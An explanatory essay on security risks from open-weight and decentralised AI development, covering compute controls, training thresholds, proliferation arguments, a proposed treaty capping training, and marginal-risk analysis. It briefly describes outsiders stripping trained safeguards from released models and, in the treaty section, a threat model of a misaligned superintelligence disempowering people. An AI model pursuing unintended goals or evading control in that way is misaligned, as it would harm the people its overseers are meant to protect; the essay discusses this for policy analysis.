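# Security risks from the democratisation and decentralisation of AI research and development

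## What has spread beyond large institutions, and where control has been exercised

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers, and anyone who has the file can run and change the model. Until recently, only a few organisations could train a model close to the best available, because doing so took thousands of specialised chips, a data centre and the money to pay for both. Governments that wanted to monitor or slow AI development knew where it was happening, and developers decided who could use their models.

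Companies publish model weights that anyone can download, small groups adapt them, and start-ups have trained models on computers scattered across continents. "Democratisation" usually means wider access to AI, and "decentralisation" usually means spreading out the work of developing it. The security worry is that both remove control points, which are stages in the making or use of AI where someone can observe, limit or stop it.

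### One model, from chips to use

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and it has long since fallen behind frontier models (the most capable models at a given date). It is still a useful example to study because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in detail how Meta built it.

AI development starts with chips such as the H100, which Nvidia designs for data centres. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The United States has exercised control by restricting sales. In October 2022 it barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment for making them. Such controls can also be loosened. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a later arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China in return for giving the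 US government 15% of the revenue.

Meta's cluster held 24,000 of these chips in one data centre building, and the training run used up to 16,000 at a time. At 700 watts each, 16,000 chips draw more than 11 megawatts before cooling or networking, so such a site is hard to hide from a grid operator or a planning office. Meta owns its machines, but most developers rent theirs from cloud companies, and a government can require those companies to check who their customers are and to report very large jobs.

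In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) across 15.6 trillion tokens of text. A law can impose duties, such as notifying a regulator, on developers who train at this scale. In post-training, Meta trained the model further over several rounds, using example conversations and human preferences between answers, to teach it to follow instructions and use tools. Meta also added most of the model's trained safety behaviour at this stage. Training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data is called fine-tuning, and outsiders can do it too once they have the weights.

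Developers lose full control of a model once they release it. Meta released both the pre-trained and post-trained versions of its model under its own licence. A user who wants the model without its safety training can therefore download the pre-trained version, though it does not reliably follow instructions. A model hub, a website where people publish and download models, can later remove a copy but cannot recall those people already have.

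Restricting access to a model or technique does not always stop others from obtaining or reproducing it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recalls that Meta gave the weights of the original LLaMA only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later the weights were on a file-sharing network. Google withheld the code for an image-imitation technique, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. Even when a model's weights stay closed, a developer with only ordinary access to the model can train another on its outputs, so that the second model picks up some of the first's abilities. This is called distillation.

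The final step is use. Every request to a closed-weight model passes through a service where the developer can filter and monitor requests and ban accounts. These measures, together with the refusals trained into the model, are called safeguards. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, only the trained refusals remain. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. Large-scale use stays visible because serving millions of people still takes a data centre, but small-scale use is mostly hidden and may be all a determined attacker needs.

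### Why computing power became the favoured control point

Of these intervention points, policymakers have relied most on those that involve chips. The standard argument for this focus comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares computing power ("compute") with the other inputs to AI: data, algorithms and skilled people. The paper attributes four properties to compute.

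- **Detectable.** Training at the frontier takes thousands of chips in a large building with a heavy power supply.
- **Excludable.** A chip is a physical object. Its owner can refuse to let others use it, and while one party is using it nobody else can.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking capacity.
- **Made by few suppliers.** A handful of firms dominate several steps of production, and newcomers cannot enter quickly.

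The other inputs are harder to control. Once someone publishes an algorithm or a data set, copies cost almost nothing, and deleting the original does little to limit access. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled people are hard to count or compare, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them. Sastry and colleagues also rate a trained model low on detectability and only medium on excludability, which is much of the reason to act before the model exists.

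The fourth property supports the others, since a government can register chips as they leave the factory far more easily than it can find them after resale. The market shares in the 2024 paper are old. Its figure for TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced contract chipmaking, dates from 2020. But in August 2026 Barnett still called the supply chain "extremely concentrated".

Detectability is the weaker support for governing compute. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and most large data centres do work unrelated to AI. Detection also depends on frontier training happening in large, tightly connected clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could become less true within a decade if training keeps spreading out. It also reports a more radical objection from a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing"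 and that governing it would mean controlling distributed computing in general. That objection seems too strong for frontier training, which still depends on scarce, specialised chips, but it has more force against attempts to police small-scale use.

### How to count training computation

Because compute is quantifiable, laws can set a numerical line. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a widely used approximation gives the total for a training run:

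$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six comes from the work done for each token. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For Llama 3.1 405B:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

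Meta reports the same figure, which can be checked against the hardware. Meta measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each chip when 16,384 ran together, and at that rate the run would take about 67 days without interruption. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long it has had them can therefore work out an upper limit on what the site could have trained.

Model size alone is a poor guide to total training compute. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count towards the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calculates compute this way for several open models. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, almost as many as Llama, but only 13 billion are active for any token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly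 a twenty-ninth of Llama's total. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but took slightly more compute because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The main ones are these:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower marker | 10^23 | Helps identify a "general-purpose" model | In use |
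| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, safety and security duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public report at or before release | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety protocols from large developers | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notice to government, sharing of safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |

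Llama 3.1 405B's training computation is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but only 38% of the threshold used in California and New York. The EU therefore presumes that the model is dangerous enough to need extra scrutiny, while California's definition of a frontier model excludes it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's legislators conformed their definition to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's final signature to 27 March 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California also counts the computation for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that a developer applies to an earlier model, so the simple formula, which covers only pre-training, can give too low a total.

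Defenders of compute thresholds generally treat them as a first filter rather than a measure of danger. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, propose them as a filter that triggers closer inspection. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise calls training compute the most suitable first filter but an imperfect proxy for risk. Thresholds also become outdated, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission has the power to do so, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text consolidated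 to 27 July 2026.

### What "democratising AI" can mean

Companies often announce that they are democratising AI without explaining what they intend to share. Seger and colleagues separate four meanings.

Democratising *use* means making AI tools easy for many people to obtain and operate. Democratising *development* means helping more people design, build and modify the systems. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers built the language model BLOOM over a year with French government funding. Democratising *profits* means distributing the wealth AI produces. Democratising *governance* means giving the public more say in how AI is used, developed and shared.

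Wider use and development of AI create most of the security risk, because they give more people access to its capabilities. Sharing the profits from AI raises no comparable problem. Wider access to drug-discovery software would directly help mostly pharmaceutical researchers, but it could also let someone else search for toxic chemicals. A laboratory could restrict access to the software and still share the resulting medicines widely, so people can benefit from a system without being able to use it.

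Democratic governance affects security differently from the other aims of democratisation because it can conflict with them. If the public decides through a fair process that a model should be restricted, democratic governance requires less democratic access to it. An appeal to democracy therefore cannot settle whether a company should publish a model's weights.

### Open models and dispersed training

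Two questions often run together in this debate: who may have a finished model, and where the computers that trained it stood.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, whether or not the training data and code are public. A fully open-source model in the strict sense, such as OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, also comes with its training data and code, so others can study how it was made and, with enough chips, train it again. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to run or fine-tune a model, since the weights are enough for that.

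*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training a model across several locations, which policy writing had often blurred. *Distributed training* uses several distant data centres under one coordinating organisation. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. Developers usually do so to get enough electricity, since the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and few single sites can supply what the next ones need. *Decentralised training* uses computers that many parties contribute, with little or no central coordination. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections, using methods that meant the machines needed to exchange updates only once every 38 minutes.

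Distributed training is separate from openness, since GPT-4.5 was trained in a distributed way but is closed, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on a single cluster and is open. For a regulator, distributed and fully decentralised training differ mostly in accountability. A distributed run still has a company behind it that can be held responsible. A fully decentralised run would have no operator to order to stop, and the network could replace any computer that dropped out. As of 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that was fully decentralised, though some developers had made it their stated goal. INTELLECT-1 drew on many contributors but still had an organisation behind it.

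### Three answers to the spread

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier AI development. They would track chips, gather large clusters into monitored data centres and prohibit training above a threshold if they judged the danger too great. The controls apply at the training stage because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Once a catastrophically dangerous model is released, anyone with a few chips can use it, and Barnett considers its release almost impossible to reverse.

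Others welcome the spread and want to speed it up. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the same four properties of compute but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if a few suppliers and data centres form a bottleneck, a training method suited to consumer machines "attacks this bottleneck directly" and lets networks of smaller actors build capable models of their own. People who hold this view fear concentrated power at least as much as misuse. Some also doubt that restriction makes anyone safer. That doubt is the thesis of *The Open-Weight Paradox*, although the paper would keep some hardware-level control and suggests subsidised trials of chips with built-in governance features.

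The remaining option is to assume that capable models will become available to many people and to strengthen the defences of whatever they might be used to attack. Kryś and colleagues lean this way without taking a side on decentralisation. They call for more research on the resilience of society, and for judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. In their view, governments may not need to intervene if such models stay well behind the frontier and defenders use the lag (the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one) to build protections.

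## The case for limiting who can obtain powerful AI

People who want to limit access to powerful AI often call its spread "proliferation", a term from arms control. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, uses the word in *AI governance challenges part 3* for the rapid spread of cutting-edge models through open release, leaks or theft. The Centre would restrict open release only for high-risk models, and would set security standards to make theft harder.

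In *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a project to trace how malicious groups could obtain AI at any stage, through software, hardware or skilled people. UNIDIR said policy debate had reduced the problem to armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons, so it planned case studies on commercial drones converted for combat and malicious uses of language models. More than a year later, Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, found that UNIDIR's concern was still justified, that risks from malicious groups were growing and that policy lagged behind the technology.

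### Dangerous abilities and irreversible release

The argument starts from the claim that a capable enough model could let a few people do harm that once required a state or a large organisation. The usual examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) lists cyberattacks and weapons development among the possible misuses of civilian AI, but reports that experts disagree about how likely and how severe these misuses are.

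In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conceded that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against taking this as evidence of safety, since the models' abilities were improving quickly. Their warning seems right about what models can do, because a weak model's record is poor evidence about a stronger one. But if many people could misuse a tool and few try, that should lower estimates of how often people will try to misuse the next one.

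Özcan and colleagues point out that release is also irreversible, because anyone can copy an open-weight model and keep it offline. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA for under $600. The researchers took it offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed on the web. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

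A developer cannot take back a model after releasing it, so when nobody knows what the model can do, waiting keeps both choices open. This matters more for AI than for most products because developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after release, and outsiders can remove its safeguards. But waiting leaves researchers and businesses without the model in the meantime, and it achieves little if another developer releases something equivalent.

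### Many holders, unequal risks

Suppose each holder of a powerful model has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster over some period, and the holders act independently. The chance that at least one of $N$ holders does so is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each holder's chance of causing a disaster, $p$, is 1%, the total chance of disaster is 4.9% with five holders and 63% with 100. The total risk rises almost thirteenfold even though no individual has become more reckless.

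Both assumptions behind this result are doubtful. The risks from holders of the same model are not independent, because they all depend on whether that model can help cause a disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it can, and that if it can, each holder has a 10% chance of causing one. Each holder's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance of a disaster cannot exceed 10%, however many people have the model. Holders are not equally risky either. Most people would never attempt mass harm, so the table also shows a case in which five holders each carry a 1% risk and everyone else carries 0.01%.

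| Number of holders | Independent, 1% each | Shared uncertainty about the model | Five risky holders, the rest at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% | 14% |

These figures are illustrative, but in the last column the risk depends far more on who the holders are than on how many there are. The simple version of the argument suggests keeping the number of holders as low as possible, whereas here a developer that could exclude the five risky ones could admit hundreds of others at little extra risk. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which most models would stay open but only credentialed researchers could download the riskiest, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Others could experiment with those models in a closed environment without obtaining the weights.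 A developer that offers a model for public download cannot choose who holds it. The formula also leaves out holders who use the model to prevent disasters, and they could lower the total risk.

The least careful developer also influences the standard that others apply. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, recounts how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI fine-tuned a version to perform malicious tasks, concluded that this version was no more dangerous than other existing models, and released gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

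OpenAI's test was sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. As a general rule, however, it means that each release raises the level of danger against which developers judge the next, so the most permissive developer gradually sets the standard for everyone. Petropoulos and colleagues call each new open-weight model "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" and want shared thresholds that do not rise with each release.

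### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning developers can release too many AI systems. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why with a simple model. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value to the common good, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The action happens if even one person goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

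Suppose that releasing a model would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that developers' errors in estimating this value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial. By the same formula used above for disasters with many holders, the chance of a mistaken release is about 50% with four developers and 97% with 20. The average of the developers' estimates would probably have shown correctly that release was harmful. When release would be beneficial, having many developers does no harm, because someone will almost certainly go ahead.

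In the paper's clearest historical case, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position become more reluctant to act alone. In one version of their model, two people who cannot communicate should each act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. People who can communicate might vote or defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources), and the pause held until a conference settled on safety guidelines the next year. National laws are a weaker remedy for AI, because the country most optimistic about a release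 can permit it, and the release then affects every other country.

AI developers only partly fit the model of the unilateralist's curse. They read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are partly shared, which weakens the curse. But they also gain money or reputation from releases, whereas the model assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. This incentive to release probably raises the risk by more than the shared errors lower it.

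A more basic objection is that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, states this general claim in its title. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies suppressed dissent so heavily that some extra unilateral action was useful. The size of the problem therefore remains uncertain for AI, where a culture of publishing is already strong. The curse is a reason to pool judgements before an irreversible release, but it does not imply that the pooled judgement will always favour secrecy.

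### How the routes of spread combine

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) identifies five routes by which AI could escape controls built around large data centres: small models, hidden models, models that users augment after training, decentralised development, and open weights. Each route makes others easier. Better algorithms let more people afford to train a capable model, and their smaller training runs are easier to hide and to spread across computers in different places. Open weights let people skip the most expensive stage of development and use their limited computing power to augment the model.

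A policy that closes only one route to powerful AI is weaker because other routes remain open. A compute threshold, for instance, misses a small model that gained its abilities through distillation. Kembery suggests a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help discover better algorithms and so reduce the compute everyone else needs. But Kembery is cautious about timing, because progress in shrinking models could reach a limit.

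### A treaty to cap training

The most restrictive version of this view would stop anyone from building more powerful general models. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their main fear is misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned superintelligence, far more capable than people at every mental task, could disempower or kill everyone, whoever had built it. If so, carefully vetting who can obtain it would not be enough.

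The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times that amount. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and further training of existing models could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Governments would locate existing AI chips and put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) under supervision. People could keep using current models.

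The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. At the per-chip speed Meta measured, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an illegal run on an unsupervised cluster would be impractically slow. The cluster limit is less useful for enforcing the lower threshold, because the same 16 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

Better algorithms would erode both limits. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the five-year run would take under seven months after two years. After a little more than four years, an ability that once required 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^22, and developers could reach it without approval. The agreement would therefore restrict research into more capable general AI as well, which its proponents admit is "normally a bad idea".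 They think compliance could be verified because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They acknowledge other costs: lost benefits from better AI, the surrender of America's lead, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, and powers that a government could abuse. The governing council poses another problem, because the United States and China would each hold a veto. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, with the most pessimistic member able to block something worthwhile. Either government could therefore stop a necessary tightening of the rules or a justified relaxation.

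Whether a worldwide ban on AI training and research is worth its drawbacks depends largely on the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues, who propose such a ban, say that many experts put the risk at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept such odds in another field. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, and worries mainly about terrorists, has much less reason to accept the ban. As of 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no political will for it, and they offered a staged version that begins with transparency measures.

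### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The treaty's preamble follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear comparison works best for chips because, like the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, they are physical objects that few places can make and inspectors can count.

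The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for finished models. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Readers learned how the weapon worked but had no fissile material. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the working product and can copy it at almost no cost. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than those on physical goods. Khawam (2026) sees a role for such controls on published weights only at the right chokepoints, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

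The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb also depends on physical constants, while the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. The same model file may write software for a hospital and help an attacker, so inspectors cannot separate civilian from military versions as they can with uranium, by enrichment level. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025), the programme for an event at the United Nations, treated the meaning of proliferation for such a general-purpose technology as an open question.

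Nuclear controls have survived failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, yet the number of nuclear states stayed lower than it might have been. Scher and colleagues think a single failure with superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, controls on superintelligence that worked only as well as nuclear controls would not be good enough. For lesser dangers, such as models that help with cyberattacks, slowing and limiting their spread to a similar degree would be a considerable achievement.

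### What delay could achieve

Defenders of restriction can argue that delaying the spread of powerful AI is worthwhile even if, as critics often say, the technology will spread anyway. A delay would give researchers time to work on alignment and governments time to prepare for unemployment or concentrated power. It would also help against attacks that defenders can eventually stop. Scher and colleagues give the example of software, where AI may one day help to secure all critical systems, but attackers could have capable models before that work is finished. They doubt that defence will ever catch up with some other threats, possibly including biological weapons, and in those cases a delay only postpones the danger.

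The length of the delay depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They want a halt that could last decades, though they allow that five years might reduce the risk substantially. A long halt would also give secret projects more time to succeed. They accept that leaders might eventually have to choose between tolerating that risk and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

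## The case for open and widely shared development

A treaty that could halt AI development for decades would let a few governments decide which models anyone may build. Supporters of open development consider that power dangerous in itself, and they have similar worries about a few companies owning all the best models.

Their position won broad corporate support in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the push to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models, while the Trump administration was considering action against open models. More than 270 organisations had signed the resulting open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), by 3 August. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mozilla and two start-ups that work on decentralised training, Prime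 Intellect and Nous Research. Many signatories would profit from open models. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers.

### Concentrated control as a security risk

If thousands of organisations rely on the same few models, one flaw can harm all of them at once. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened computers everywhere because so many used processors based on Intel and ARM designs. They expect open models to reduce the risk because users can customise them, so the customised models would not all fail in the same way.

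It is unclear how much variety this produces. Fine-tuned copies of one popular model may share its flaws, and a few developers dominate open models too. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models most used on it in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In the Artifacts interview *Open it up*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, called this a concentration risk, just like the American dominance of closed models.

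In *How to build to break the intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because they depend on their work. They fear that AI that could do all of that work would remove this reason to educate people, pay them or listen to them. They call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil-rich states whose rulers neglect citizens they do not need to tax. They think putting a single AI system or committee in charge of the world would be even worse, because everything would depend on it. They want to spread AI widely, and to build defences against misuse so that governments have less reason to centralise it.

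Open weights alone would solve only part of that problem. If AI did all the work, everyone could have a copy of the same free model while a few owners still held the chips and power stations needed to run it at scale.

A developer that publishes its weights still decides what to train next and whether to publish it. Groups working on decentralised training want to change this by spreading out the training itself. *BlockTrain* is motivated by the view that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, complains in a post that outsiders cannot help make large AI models as they can with open-source software. USV, an investor in Pluralis, quotes the post.

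Prime Intellect (2024) set out to let people become co-owners of AI models by contributing computing power, code, data, money or expertise. In *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), it described its goal as "making it possible for anyone to build frontier AI". By July 2026 it was selling companies the means to improve models on their own products through reinforcement learning, which it says reduces the control held by the few laboratories that can afford pre-training. That would spread the ability to develop AI among many businesses, but it falls short of public co-ownership.

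### What outsiders can do with the weights

Some safety research requires access to the numbers inside a model. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the calculations that lead to an answer, which an ordinary chat window does not show. Kapoor and colleagues also describe researchers who needed a model without safety filters because they were simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them. A downloaded copy stays available, which makes research reproducible but also makes release dangerous.

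Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), takes this argument furthest. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* reports an internal memo in which Tang wrote that safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. According to TechNode (2026), Tang also made "extreme safety governance" one of the company's four technical priorities and singled out interpretability as a research direction. Z.ai's models spread abroad because they were free, so the company has a commercial interest in openness.

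Researchers cannot carry out every kind of scrutiny with a model's weights alone. To trace the source of a model's bias, they also need the training data, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases supplied the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The closed environment that Özcan and colleagues propose for the riskiest models would be enough for many experiments, but a developer that ran one would decide who could scrutinise its model.

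### Privacy and uninterrupted use

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to anyone. With closed models, privacy can conflict with safety. When Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 in 2026, it required that customer data be kept for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

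Customers of a closed model can also lose it without warning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that day. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

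The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed foreign customers that a decision in Washington could remove a tool they depended on. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that governments are increasingly worried about relying on other countries for AI, and Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. Mozilla's favourite examples of alternatives to this dependence are small projects. In one, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

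People who have downloaded an open model can keep their copy, but they may not get the next version. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced open models.

### Tools for defenders

After Washington restricted a frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts signed a letter arguing that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, according to The Next Web. The signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models can get in the way of this work. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes security engineers whose legitimate research triggers an automatic filter that switches them to a different model mid-task. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites the model hub Hugging Face,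 which needed an open model to analyse an attack on itself.

These complaints show that defenders need reliable access to capable models with fewer filters. Developers could give vetted security teams this access without publishing the weights. The case for publication is stronger for defenders that an American company would be slow to vet, such as a small firm or a hospital in a poor country.

### How to measure marginal risk

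Whether these benefits justify a release depends on how much harm it would add. Kapoor and colleagues drew on methods from computer security to devise a six-step framework for estimating this marginal risk. The framework can be illustrated with spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for one particular person, often to steal a password.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. Here a small criminal gang uses an open-weight model to write personal emails to a company's employees. An intelligence agency would need a separate analysis.
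2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Gangs already write such emails by hand, and some could use a closed model.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, for example.
4. Estimate what the open model adds. Filters can catch many phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, so better writing may gain the gang less than it first appears.
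5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the increase. They might use AI themselves to build better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate might assume, for instance, that models will not soon become much better at keeping up a long conversation with a victim.

The answer depends heavily on the comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose the gang writes 1,000 emails a week by hand, 10% get past the filters, and 5% of those deceive the recipient, which makes five victims. With a closed model, despite its safeguards, the gang sends 5,000 emails and deceives 25 people. With an open model, which nobody can stop it using, it sends 6,000 and deceives 30. The open model therefore adds 25 victims compared with writing by hand, but only five compared with the closed model. If better filters then let through half as many emails, those figures fall to 12.5 and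 2.5. Someone deciding whether to publish a model when closed ones are already on sale should use the smaller figure.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that did not make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues then made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop, and the available defences were weak.

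The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. Closed developers also use this reasoning when it supports their position. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic objected to the order against Fable 5 partly because other public models could find the same minor flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

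Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. It does not compare benefits with risks, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open models often point to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. The Linux Foundation cites estimates that 76% to 99% of commercial software projects contain open-source code. The foundation argues that software became safer when many people could inspect it, and that AI models will too.

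The comparison with open-source software works less well for dangerous abilities. When someone finds a hole in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix, and users have good reason to install it because the hole endangers them. A model's ability to help with an attack endangers other people, so anyone who downloaded the model for that purpose will keep the old version. Programmers can also read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers whose effects researchers mostly have to discover by experiment. The Centre for Future Generations also treats the two separately, although it accepts that community review generally improves software security.

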